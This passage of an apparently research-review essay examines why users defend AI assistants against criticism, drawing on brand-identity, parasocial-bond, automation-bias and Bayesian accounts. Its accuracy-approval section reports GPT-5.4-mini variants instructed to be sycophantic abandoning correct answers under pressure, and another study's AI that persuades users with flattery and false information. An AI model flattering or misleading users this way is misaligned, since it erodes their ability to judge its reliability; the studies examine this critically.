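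The changes in the scores are evidence against the first half of that conclusion. Investment intention was 2.15 points lower for 117th place than for 82nd place among strong identifiers, but only 0.83 points lower among weak identifiers. For last place, the drops were 4.13 and 2.42 points, respectively. Strong identifiers started with a much higher opinion and lowered it more, so they were not more resistant in the sense of changing their minds less. The bottom of the scale may have limited how far weak identifiers could fall after the worst article, but their score after the moderate one was 3.33, which left plenty of room to fall further.

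The strong identifiers did show some signs of bias. They rated the 117th-place article's portrayal of the company as less negative than weak identifiers did (−1.25 against −2.35, on a scale from −5 to 5), although they had also viewed the average ranking more favorably. When asked for their thoughts, one wrote, "Good idea to stay with it if I want to support ethical companies." That may be motivated reasoning, but it is also a sensible answer from someone who invests partly for ethical reasons.

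The shoppers had only just learned of the company, and the article criticized its earnings, not its ethics. Einwiller and colleagues suspected that even moderately bad news about its ethics would have affected people who identified strongly with the company more, because it would have undermined their reason for doing so, but they left this for future research. White similarly suggested that an admirer of Apple who learned of bad conditions in its suppliers' factories might stop identifying with the brand.

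In *Moderators of the negativity effect*, Liu, Wang and Wu (2009) found that commitment to a retailer and identification with it softened people's reactions to moderately negative publicity about the retailer, but not to extremely negative publicity.

Germann, Grewal and Srivastava (2014), in *Product Recalls and the Moderating Role of Brand Commitment*, found that commitment softened consumers' reactions to minor recalls but intensified their reactions to severe ones, where the product could cause serious injury or death. They found this in both a laboratory experiment and an event study, a method that usually tracks share prices around an announcement. The experiment is more direct evidence about customers, because share prices mainly reflect what investors expect. Penn State's *Brand loyalty not always benefit, study finds* reports that commitment also helped companies when a recall was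 ambiguous.

### When love turns to hate

*The bitter breakup* (Johnson, Matear and Thomson, 2010) reports that customers who loved a brand sometimes turn against it and become committed to harming the company. Grégoire, Tripp and Legoux (2014) followed customers who had complained online about a firm. Those who had been close to the firm gave up their wish for revenge more slowly than other customers, came to avoid the firm more quickly, and were more receptive to an apology or compensation.

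Customers who feel close to a firm may forgive its failure or want revenge, depending on whom they blame. In *The effects of relationship quality on customer retaliation*, Grégoire and Fisher hypothesize that close customers want revenge less than others do if they think the firm could not have prevented the failure ("love is blind"), and more if they think it could have ("love becomes hate"). *Double jeopardy*, a study of online complainants, found that close customers shifted from "love is blind" to "love becomes hate" after repeated failures. By then, a conciliatory reply from the company increased their desire for revenge.

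Weitzl, Hutzinger and Wagner (2023), in *I am ashamed of my brand-self!*, attribute the reversal to shame. A customer whose favourite brand lets them down may feel foolish for choosing it and turn that feeling into anger at the brand. Their survey of 660 consumers and experiment with 1,616 supported this account, and the anger was stronger among people who identified more with the brand.

Weitzl and colleagues also suggest that other researchers had found people who identify with a brand so forgiving because reading bad publicity about it is different from suffering the failure oneself. A devoted ChatGPT user who reads about a stranger's lawsuit may defend the product. If the same user later loses their job because of the chatbot's advice, identity could make them angrier than someone who had never cared about it. Merlo, Eisingerich and Hoyer (2023), in *Immunizing customers against negative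 brand-related information*, likewise warn companies that self-brand connections and brand love do not always protect them.

### What an AI user might identify with

With AI assistants, it is often unclear which brand would be part of the user's identity. The campaigners for GPT-4o attacked OpenAI, so a connection with the company cannot explain their loyalty. They may have identified with the model, and perhaps also with something of their own, such as their skill at writing prompts (the instructions a user gives a chatbot) or the workflows that some GPT-4o users had built around the model.

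Suppose a designer has spent a year learning how to get good work out of a chatbot, and colleagues come to the designer for help. A report that the chatbot is unreliable makes that skill look less valuable. The designer can reply that the testers did not know how to prompt the chatbot. This may well be true, and the designer can judge it better than most people. But it is also the kind of justification that Kunda thought people look for when they want to reject a conclusion.

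People who identify with their skill at prompting should behave differently from people who identify with a brand. The designer could switch to a rival chatbot without much regret if the same skill worked there. They might accept a report that ChatGPT invents sources, but resist a report that skilled prompting makes no difference to accuracy. A user who identified with ChatGPT itself would have more reason to dispute the first report. A researcher could test this by showing both reports to both kinds of user and comparing their reactions.

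Criticism of AI assistants is also more personal than most criticism of brands. A report that a chatbot flatters people suggests that its satisfied users have fallen for flattery, whereas news of manufacturing problems at Mercedes-Benz doesn't reflect on its drivers' judgement. The #keep4o campaigners objected to the words "addiction" and "delusion", and anyone might take offence at being described that way, even without a self-brand connection. Self-affirmation might calm such a person too. An experiment on AI users would therefore need to separate criticism of the product from criticism of the people who use it.

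No known experiment has measured people's self-brand connection with a chatbot and then shown them a critical report about that chatbot. The nearest research consists of surveys. Lukianchuk (2024), in a master's thesis, asked 321 people who had interacted with AI agents about their "self-AI connection" and their worries over ethics and transparency. This comes close to what such an experiment would measure, but worrying about AI in general differs from reading evidence against an assistant one uses.

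*I am proud of using ChatGPT*, a survey of 568 people in mainland China, linked the bandwagon effect (doing something because many others do) to habitual use of the chatbot, and habitual use to pride in using it. This pride suggests that using ChatGPT can affect how people see themselves. But because pride and habit went together, a proud user who ignores a warning may be doing so out of pride or habit.

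Other researchers have treated chatbots as part of marketing. *Enhancing parasocial brand experience and brand equity* (2025) used a 2023 survey of 210 people about ChatGPT to examine brand equity, the value that a name adds to a product. *A glimpse into the AI* surveyed 388 people about whether talking to chatbots made them more attached to a brand and readier to recommend it. These surveys concern how people come to favour a brand, so they do not show how people respond when someone criticises it.

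If the brand findings carry over to assistants, identity should protect an assistant's reputation best when a report is ambiguous or the fault is minor. The most serious allegations against GPT-4o concerned deaths, so users who identified with the model might have turned against it. Many kept defending it, although nobody recorded what most of them thought of the lawsuits. They may have doubted allegations that no court had yet ruled on, or felt less betrayed because the harm happened to other people. They may also have defended the model for reasons other than identity.

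## The view that users defend an assistant as they would a friend

When people hear an accusation against a friend, they usually ask for the friend's side of the story and look for an innocent explanation, and they may stand by the friend even if the accusation is true. According to the friendship view, some users treat an AI assistant the same way. Someone who turned to a chatbot for company during a divorce may feel that it deserves the benefit of the doubt, and that dropping it over a newspaper article would be disloyal.

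The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* describes loyalty as persevering in an association that a person is committed to for its own sake, and gives close friendship as the central example. Someone who dropped a friend at the first bad report would hardly count as loyal. In its strongest form, the friendship view holds that users who defend an assistant are doing what a good friend does, not reasoning badly. If they are making a mistake, it is treating a chatbot as a friend at all.

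On the friendship view, users defend the assistant to protect their relationship with it, whereas the identity view explains the defence as a way to protect their self-image. Psychologists explain forgiveness in close relationships in two ways. People may feel empathy for the offender, or they may want to keep the relationship and so judge the offence kindly. Donovan and Priester (2020), in *Exploring the Psychological Processes That Underlie Interpersonal Forgiveness*, set out to replicate and extend the second explanation, which is a form of motivated reasoning. They studied forgiveness between people, so applying this explanation to chatbots is an extrapolation.

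### From television hosts to chatbots

A parasocial relationship is a bond that someone feels with a media figure who does not know them. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced the idea in 1956, writing about radio, television and film. Reagle's *Parasocial relationships, 'stans', and 'try guys'* quotes their observations that audiences met remote celebrities as if the celebrities were their peers, and that performers worked hard to create "an illusion of intimacy". Schramm's *Parasocial Interactions and Relationships* explains that the bond is one-sided because the performer's actions reach the viewer, but the viewer's reactions cannot reach the performer.

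*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. It identified three features that can make the relationship seem mutual: the chatbot responds to what the user has just written, remembers earlier conversations, and seems to have a mind of its own. None of this requires the chatbot to have real feelings. Some users knew that the companion was artificial and still felt guilt, obligation or grief.

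Researchers disagree about whether "parasocial" is still the right word for a user's bond with a chatbot. Some keep it because the chatbot has no human experience to share. Others find it too narrow for a system that can reply, remember and change the course of a conversation. *Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that treat AI companionship as a new kind of parasocial bond, with simulated reciprocity and emotional memory.

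These differences could make users more loyal than fans. According to the HBS AI Institute, De Freitas points out that AI companions appear to need care as well as give it, whereas a television presenter rarely seems to need one particular viewer. But unlike most fans, chatbot users have direct experience of what they are loyal to, so some of their apparent charity may be ordinary judgement.

### How fans judge admired figures after wrongdoing

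Fans usually learn of a celebrity's misconduct from the news, much as users learn of a chatbot's failures. In two studies, Osterman and Hecmanczuk (2019, *Parasocial forgiveness*) found that people who had felt closer to a media figure before an offence were more forgiving afterwards. They also felt closer to the figure at the time of the study, and their forgiveness partly explained this.

When the baseball player Josh Hamilton relapsed into drinking, fans discussed it on the Texas Rangers' official website. An analysis of 474 posts found that some fans refused to forgive him because they thought the relapse revealed flaws in his character. Others forgave him without needing to deny that he had been drinking. They offered support, described how hard addiction is, or said that anyone can fail.

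Closeness does not always lead to forgiveness. In three experiments about a sports celebrity's ethical lapse, people with a strong parasocial bond were more forgiving than those with a weak one if the athlete had been trying to protect something, but less forgiving if the athlete had been out for gain. *Characterising the Influence of Parasocial Experience on the Media Figures' Audiences*, a review of earlier research, likewise found that fans are often more forgiving but that severe misconduct can break the bond. Only five of the studies it covered looked at how fans think about the figure, rather than how they feel or act.

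If motives matter this much, people may forgive chatbots more easily than celebrities. A fan who decides that an athlete cheated for money can blame only the athlete, but a user who learns that a chatbot has been flattering people can still see the chatbot as kind and blame the company that trained it for being greedy.

Chatbots also apologise easily. In *Fandom, forgiveness and future support*, Sandlin and Gracyalny had 427 adults each watch two of four apologies that public figures had posted on YouTube, and found that being a fan was related to how people received the apologies. Unlike a public figure addressing everyone at once, a chatbot can apologise personally to each user who complains. This may make its mistakes easier to excuse, although Sandlin and Gracyalny did not test that.

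### An experiment with warmer and colder AI

Surveys of fans and users cannot show whether a warm manner causes attachment, because people choose whom to follow and which chatbot to use. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by randomly assigning people to warmer or colder versions of the same AI. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to it only once.

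The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings outsiders can modify. They found a pattern in its internal activity associated with relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, expressing emotion and claiming personal experiences. By adding or subtracting this pattern in different amounts, they made five versions, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking). Roughly half of the participants discussed personal and emotional topics, and the rest discussed British policy.

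Each week, participants answered questions about four signs of attachment. The table shows how much higher the average score was, on a 100-point scale, with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones.

| Sign of attachment | What it covered | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | Sadness when the conversations ended | 6.04 |
| Perceived understanding | Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | 10.34 |
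| Reliance | Wanting to discuss problems with the AI between sessions, or using its advice | 2.71 |
| Self-disclosure | Feeling comfortable sharing personal information | 2.47 |

Attachment peaked at a moderate setting of about +0.5. The most eager version put people off, perhaps because its claims of feelings and experiences seemed excessive for a machine. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model released in 2025 would score about 0.28 on the same scale, fairly near the peak.

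People enjoyed the warmer versions less over time. In the first session they rated them 11 points more engaging than the colder versions, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Over the same month, separation distress rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, and faster with warmer versions. Most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. However, participants also came to feel less understood, so only some signs of attachment grew as enjoyment fell.

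At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. They reported much more separation distress than those who left without saying goodbye (65.6 against 35.9). But many people who had talked to the coldest version also said goodbye, and the warmer and colder groups did not differ significantly overall, so some participants were probably just being polite.

The trial supports one part of this view, that people can come to see an AI as more like a friend. The warmer versions moved people's perception of the AI 14.48 points from "tool" towards "friend", although most still thought of it as more of a tool. Kirk and colleagues did not show participants any criticism of the AI, so whether people defend a friendly AI against evidence remains untested.

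Participants found the warmer versions more likeable but rated them no more helpful than the colder ones (a difference of 0.22 points). This counts against the idea that fondness generally biases users' judgement of an AI. Fondness might still bias them when someone criticises the AI, which a similar trial could test by showing participants a critical report at the end.

### Grief after the Replika update

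On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. Replika's parent company, Luka, responded by removing erotic role-play for users worldwide. Chatbots that had taken part in it now replied "let's change the subject". Luka had not warned users, and many did not know why their companions had changed. In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the earlier version.

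De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, studied 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. After the update, negative posts rose from about 23 a day to about 141, while positive posts rose only from 24 to 60. The researchers read 100 of the posts their software had classified as sad. Sixty attributed the sadness to changes in the user's Replika, and forty described losing it altogether.

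In a separate survey, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things forever and rated how much they would mourn each on a 100-point scale. Replika scored 64, below a pet (75) but well above a favourite brand (47). Users expected to be about as disappointed to lose a favourite app as to lose Replika, but to mourn the app less. This suggests that the bond differs from liking a product, at least among people who follow Replika's official channels, where the researchers recruited participants.

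De Freitas and colleagues also tested what makes an update feel like a loss by asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine one. When the update made the companion cold and rejecting, the users' average mourning score was 51, compared with 8 when the companion stayed the same. The score for the cold companion fell to 39 if users could return to the old version.

In another experiment, 302 users imagined improvements to the app. Better language skills raised the mourning score only from 14 to 21. It reached 40 when the companion could also talk to thousands of people at once and was in love with over 600 of them. Both groups agreed that the new version was technically more capable. The researchers concluded that people grieve when they think the original companion has gone. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships (2026)* similarly proposes that users first judge whether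 the companion's identity has stayed the same, and grieve only if they decide it hasn't.

The same pattern appeared more weakly among ChatGPT users. In a later paper, described in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026), De Freitas and colleagues compared 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after Replika's update, and from 20% to 33% after OpenAI launched GPT-5. Some users in both groups wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". People who post on Reddit about a chatbot are probably more devoted to it than most users, as De Freitas acknowledged.

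### Defending the persona and attacking the company

If users defend an assistant as they would a friend, their loyalty should go to the persona, the particular character they talk to. They might then defend the persona while attacking the company behind it, and even try to move the persona to a competitor's product. On the simplest version of the identity view, by contrast, users identify with the brand and should defend the company.

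Replika users mostly behaved this way. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321, and De Freitas and colleagues found anger and disgust in posts about the company and the money users had paid. Other posts expressed affection for the companion or shared ways to get around the new restrictions. But some users mocked their Replikas for behaving inconsistently.

The refund requests are weak evidence of friendship, because any customer might want their money back after a company removed a feature they had paid for. The sadness is stronger evidence, because people who had lost only a feature would have less reason to write that they had lost someone.

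A similar split appeared in China. On 15 July 2026, at least two chatbot platforms withdrew the humanlike characters that users had created. New rules took effect the same day, forbidding services to flatter users excessively or draw them into emotional dependence. *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026) describes users who complained about the platforms or sued them, and who copied out years of conversations to try to recreate their companions on their own computers. Some insisted that they were not emotionally dependent and were only defending their digital intellectual property, but 姜 thought they were avoiding the word "love".

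Not everyone who was attached to a chatbot joined the protest. One woman, who ran a hotpot restaurant and regarded her chatbot as her partner, told 姜 that you can't fight a big technology company. She also did not try to move the chatbot elsewhere. Some users felt that a transferred companion would no longer be the same one, even with the same data and memories.

ChatGPT users have also tried to keep a persona when the underlying model changes. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT (2026)* describes people preserving their companions by writing instructions for their behaviour or moving them to other AI platforms. OpenAI tried to build GPT-4o's warmth into newer models, but four people with AI companions told Semafor in *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* that some users were still mourning. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now significant social events*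 quotes a #keep4o protester who dismissed the argument that GPT-5 was cleverer by saying, "A lot of smart people are assholes."

All these cases fit the prediction, but they do not rule out identity as the explanation, because users who identified with the model or with a character they had created would also attack a company that took it away. Self-affirmation could help distinguish the two explanations, since it should calm users who are protecting their self-image more than users who are protecting a friend.

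A more serious limitation is that in each case the company had changed or removed the chatbot, which gave users a reason to be angry with the company whatever they thought of the evidence of harm. A better test would be a critical report about a chatbot that the company continued to offer and defend. If the friendship view is right, attached users would still excuse the persona, perhaps by blaming its training. The Replika user who blamed programming for her chatbot's violent remarks fits this pattern, but she is only one person.

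### Whether affection makes people closed-minded

Someone who has a bond with a chatbot cares about it, but people can care about a friend and still judge them accurately. A man may believe the jury that found his friend guilty of fraud and still visit him in prison. Forgiveness even requires accepting some of the evidence, because otherwise there is nothing to forgive. The studies of fans therefore show mainly that loyalty can survive bad news that people believe, and are much weaker evidence that closeness makes people disbelieve it.

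De Freitas told Boles that attachment to an AI "is not problematic per se" and can give people a sense of security, but he worried that it leaves them vulnerable to the company's decisions. The review Dolan covered found that people's involvement with chatbots varies widely, so it is hard to predict from a bond alone how someone will respond to criticism.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 114 conversations that 110 adults had with Replika or Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. They looked for signs of emotional overreliance, meaning support-seeking that becomes compulsive, crowds out other people or weakens the user's autonomy. At least one sign appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but observable harm in only 10.5%.

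One of the patterns they describe, leaving important judgements to the chatbot, could make users resist evidence of its failures. Such a user might ask the chatbot whether a critical report about it was true, and accept its answer. Another user might be just as fond of the chatbot but read the report and decide for themselves. A questionnaire that measured only affection could give both users the same score.

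Semafor interviewed Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother who considers herself married to Lucian, her ChatGPT companion. Despite this strong attachment, she was working with a human therapist to cut her time with Lucian from 15 hours a day to eight.

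## The view that misplaced trust, not loyalty, explains the resistance

People can wrongly dismiss evidence against an AI assistant without wanting to protect it. Suppose a bookkeeper asks a chatbot 200 tax questions in a year and notices only one of its ten wrong answers. The bookkeeper also assumes that software is good at this kind of work, and likes it when the chatbot praises a question. When a newspaper reports that the chatbot makes serious mistakes about tax law, the bookkeeper thinks the story must be exaggerated. Yet the bookkeeper has no affection for the chatbot and would readily switch to a cheaper one.

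If most users are like the bookkeeper, misplaced trust can explain their resistance without identity or friendship. They trust the assistant more than it deserves because they miss its errors, expect it to work and enjoy its flattery. The best argument for this view is that researchers have found signs of all these tendencies in people who had just started using an AI system and had no time to become attached to it. But experiments on newcomers cannot show whether attachment adds to the resistance of people who have used an assistant for years.

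### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated output and overlook signs that it is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, describes two forms. People make errors of commission when they follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system did not flag. A nurse who gives the wrong dose because a chatbot recommended it makes an error of commission. A tenant who signs a lease because a chatbot found no unfair terms in it makes an error of omission if the chatbot missed one.

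Errors of omission are probably harder to learn from, because the chatbot has made no statement that later turns out to be false. If a tenant loses a deposit after a chatbot leaves out something they needed to know, they may blame the landlord and think no less of the chatbot.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on AI risks, says people make both kinds of error with older automated systems in settings such as aviation. It also cites evidence of automation bias in decisions made with AI, including medical diagnosis. Pilots and doctors generally use whatever system their employer provides, so they are unlikely to miss its errors out of loyalty.

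### Effort and attitudes in an experiment with 2,784 people

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people in the United States who do small online tasks for pay. The participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors. Each participant checked ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

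Some participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while others also had to type in the right figure. The extra work made people accept more suggestions, both wrong and right. Those who had to type were slightly more accurate overall (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for participants' other characteristics.

This is weaker evidence about checking than it may seem, because participants had to type only if they decided a suggestion was wrong. Some may have noticed an error and let it pass to save time, which would be reliance without trust. The kinds of error they caught are more informative. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Many people who missed those errors might have missed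 them no matter how suspicious they were.

A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes overlooked more errors and were less accurate. Sceptics caught more errors but also rejected more correct suggestions. They were more accurate partly because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. If the assistant had been right 95% of the time, rejecting correct suggestions would have lowered their accuracy more, and they might have done worse than the participants who favoured AI.

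A bond with the system cannot explain these results, since participants had no history with it. Identity is harder to rule out, because the researchers did not assign attitudes at random, and someone proud of being an early adopter of AI would probably have scored as favourable. Beck and colleagues also offered half of the participants a chance at a bonus for accuracy. The offer had no meaningful effect, but the bonus was only 75 pence and only the most accurate tenth would receive it.

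### High expectations of AI

The bookkeeper also expects the chatbot to work. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of such expectations. In it, 64 people identified letters that flashed on a screen for a twentieth of a second. They did the task once without AI and once with a sham AI that supposedly adjusted the pace to their stress. The researchers told 33 participants that the system was unreliable and had worsened earlier users' performance and increased their stress. They told the other 31 that it was reliable and had helped.

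Both groups expected to do better with the AI. On average, participants expected to score 142 out of 200 with it and 130 without it, and the description of the AI made no clear difference. "We can't make them AI doomers simply by telling them a program doesn't work," Welsch said in FCAI's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance*.

A second experiment by the same team casts some doubt on that conclusion. This time 90 people read the negative description online, and 46 of them could continue only after correctly answering questions about it. These 46 expected less of the AI than the others did (4.59 against 5.11 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant it would make no difference). They still expected it to make them faster, but no longer expected it to help them get more answers right. Some people in the first experiment may therefore have kept their high expectations because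 they had not taken in the negative description. Similarly, a chatbot user who seems unmoved by a critical report may have read only the headline.

The first experiment was also too small to reliably detect a modest effect of the description, and only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed the AI was real.

von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, tested similar expectations in a separate study, with 28 students and an ordinary computer mouse. The students repeatedly clicked on targets, and in two of the three rounds the researchers pretended that AI was improving the mouse. Expected performance rose from 3.61 to about 5.6 on a seven-point scale. The students did not click any faster or more accurately, and they did not find the mouse easier to use or the task less demanding. In interviews, however, most said they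 had noticed the AI's support, with some describing the cursor as smoother or faster.

This confirms that the label "AI" can raise expectations, but von Felten and colleagues gave no negative description, so they did not test whether expectations would stay high despite one. Their questionnaire results are evidence against the idea that high expectations protect a system's reputation once people have used it, but the interviews support that idea.

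### Accuracy and approval

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied whether people prefer an assistant that agrees with them. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its instructions. They gave the ordinary version no special instructions, told the objective version to put accuracy above agreement, and told the other two to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

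The researchers tested how often each version kept giving the right answer when repeatedly pressed to accept a wrong one. Separately, 200 people in the United States each talked with one version about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and then rated it on five-point scales. The table shows how much higher they rated the other versions than the objective one, after statistical adjustment.

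| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Ordinary | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

Participants also trusted the ordinary version more than the objective one (4.26 against 3.73). All four versions were about equally accurate on general-knowledge questions without pressure, so the objective version's advantage was that it didn't change its answers under pressure.

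Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, and the policy questions had no agreed right answer, so participants were not knowingly choosing wrong answers. The objective version may also have seemed colder, which could have lowered its ratings even if people did not mind disagreement. The experiment does show that people can trust an assistant less when it is built to challenge them. Conversations averaged only three or four exchanges, so participants hardly had time to become loyal to the more agreeable versions.

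Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one, possibly because the ordinary one was already agreeable enough. In the researchers' tests, the ordinary version took the user's side on 72% to 80% of questions where the user had stated a view.

In a second study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions, so users might have seen little evidence in their own work of which assistant was more likely to give way under pressure.

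Users may enjoy flattery even when they recognise it. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people rated a computer more highly after it flattered them, even though they knew the praise was insincere or inaccurate. If chatbots have the same effect, a GPT-4o user could accept that the model was sycophantic and still think better of it because of its praise.

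### When people abandon a system after an error

Misplaced trust does not always last. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described algorithm aversion, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it performs better than a human. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) says that people also punish the algorithm more harshly than they would a human adviser. If chatbot users always behaved this way, they would lose their misplaced trust as soon as they noticed an error, and any remaining resistance would need another explanation, such as loyalty.

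Anthis and colleagues measured how much errors reduce reliance on a generative AI tool. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing they would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The average bid was 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 cents after three, and 21 cents after five.

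Participants relied on the tool less when they had seen it make more errors, but they did not adjust fully to its record. If they had expected it to fail as often as it had in the demonstration, each attempt would have been worth an average of 45, 35 or 25 cents to them, depending on the record they saw. That is a drop of 20 cents between the best and worst records, but bids fell by only 6 cents. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and some may have doubted their ability to do so.

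The researchers expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. The difference in average bids (23 and 25 cents) was not significant.

In Beck and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the half of participants who saw three wrong suggestions at the start treated the remaining seven much as the other half did. One likely reason is that they had to spot the errors themselves, whereas Anthis and colleagues showed participants which diagrams had failed and then gave them a summary.

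*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested the effect of such feedback directly. Participants discussed reasoning questions, many about physics or probability, with an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how often participants adopted the AI's answer.

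| | AI that had always been right | AI that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Participants did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

Jones and colleagues concluded that, without feedback, the two kinds of AI were equally persuasive. People did not learn from the conversations alone which one to trust. They also tended to rely heavily on the AI from the start, before it had proved reliable, and to rely on it less only when they saw evidence of errors.

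Even feedback gave only partial protection. In the first experiment, 123 psychology students all learned the correct answers, and the last conversation was about a question they felt unsure about. Of the students whose AI had been wrong four times in a row, 61% still adopted its answer. At the end, they rated it much less reliable (2.5 out of 7) than other students rated an AI that had been right (4.1). Some of them had therefore relied on an adviser they considered unreliable. Similarly, a chatbot user might believe a critical report and still find the chatbot's next answer convincing.

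Jones and colleagues told the AI to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to give false information, so an ordinary assistant's mistakes may be easier to resist. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with the AI's success. High expectations of AI are a less likely explanation for the first experiment's results, because the instructions described the AI only as "an advisor".

Whether people show automation bias or algorithm aversion seems to depend largely on whether they find out about the errors. Chatbot users often do not, as Jones and colleagues point out, because they ask about things they do not already know. Someone who takes career advice from a chatbot may not see the result for years, and even then may not know whether the advice was to blame. AI advice also makes people less willing to say they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they are offered a reward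 for accuracy, according to *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). If people feel they already have an answer, they have less reason to look for another.

Beck and colleagues cite research in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Task difficulty and knowledge of AI also affect which tendency is stronger. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which concerns national security decisions, proposes that people's experience with AI and attitudes towards it are the main influences on automation bias. A chatbot user with a year of apparently good answers would therefore be at particular risk of automation bias.

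### How to test the view on attached users

If misplaced trust fully explains the resistance, making errors visible and answers easier to check should work as well on attached users as on others. If attached users are also protecting their identity or an assistant they see as a friend, these measures should work less well on them. These experiments show that people can overlook an assistant's failures without being loyal to it, but none of them compared attached users with others, so they don't show that loyalty makes no difference.

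Researchers could adapt Jones and colleagues' design by recruiting long-term users of a chatbot and measuring their attachment to it. The chatbot would then give them a mixture of right and wrong answers, and the researchers would tell a random half which were wrong. If this feedback reduced trust and reliance as much among attached users as among less attached users, that would support the misplaced-trust view. A smaller reduction among attached users would suggest that attachment matters, provided both groups had equally good reasons to trust the chatbot beforehand.

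The test would need to measure whether people act on the chatbot's answers, not just whether they keep using it. Someone who talks to a chatbot for company could learn to check every fact it gives and still talk to it every night.

A second experiment could vary how hard it is to check an answer. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can make people rely on AI too much, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation also helps. For the bookkeeper, a link to the exact paragraph of tax law might be enough. Many unattached users would ignore the link too, so researchers would need to compare how much it improved the decisions of attached and unattached users.

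Misplaced trust poorly explains the public campaign to save GPT-4o. People who merely overestimated the model should have accepted a replacement they believed was better, as the bookkeeper would. Instead, some campaigners held a vigil for GPT-4o, and one dismissed the argument that GPT-5 was smarter. But misplaced trust may have helped create their loyalty, because a user who enjoys a chatbot's praise and misses its mistakes has more reason to grow fond of it.

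## The view that users are weighing the evidence reasonably

Suppose a translator has used a chatbot every working day for two years and has checked thousands of its sentences against the originals. A newspaper then reports that chatbots make dangerous translation mistakes. The study behind the story tested an older model on medical leaflets, in languages the translator does not work in. The translator reads the article carefully and keeps using the chatbot.

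On the view that users are weighing the evidence reasonably, many who dismiss a critical report are reasoning as the translator does. They know more than most journalists about how the assistant performs on their own work. The report may concern a model that the company has since replaced, tasks they never give it, or failures so rare that they will probably never encounter one. On this view, keeping a good opinion of the assistant is not a sign of loyalty.

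Users can weigh evidence reasonably and still be wrong about the assistant. They have to give a report of its failures the weight it deserves, given what they already know, and apply the same standard to evidence they like. A user who ignores a report because it tested last year's model should also discount the good answers they got from that model.

### How much a report should change a user's mind

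Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds that the assistant is safe, after the report = odds before the report ÷ likelihood ratio

Here the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the report would be if the assistant were unsafe than if it were safe.

Suppose two users are each 90% sure that an assistant is safe enough, or odds of 9 to 1. Both read the same alarming article. The first thinks the newspaper had a 60% chance of publishing such an article if the assistant is unsafe, and a 20% chance if it is safe. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds fall to 3 to 1, and the user is now 75% sure. The second thinks the newspaper prints frightening stories about every AI product, and puts the chances at 60% and 50%. The ratio is only 1.2, so the odds fall to 7.5 to 1, and this user is still 88% sure.

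Both users have applied the rule correctly. They differ only in how far they trust the newspaper, though in a survey the first would look open-minded and the second stubborn.

How sure people are beforehand also affects how far they move, as the table shows.

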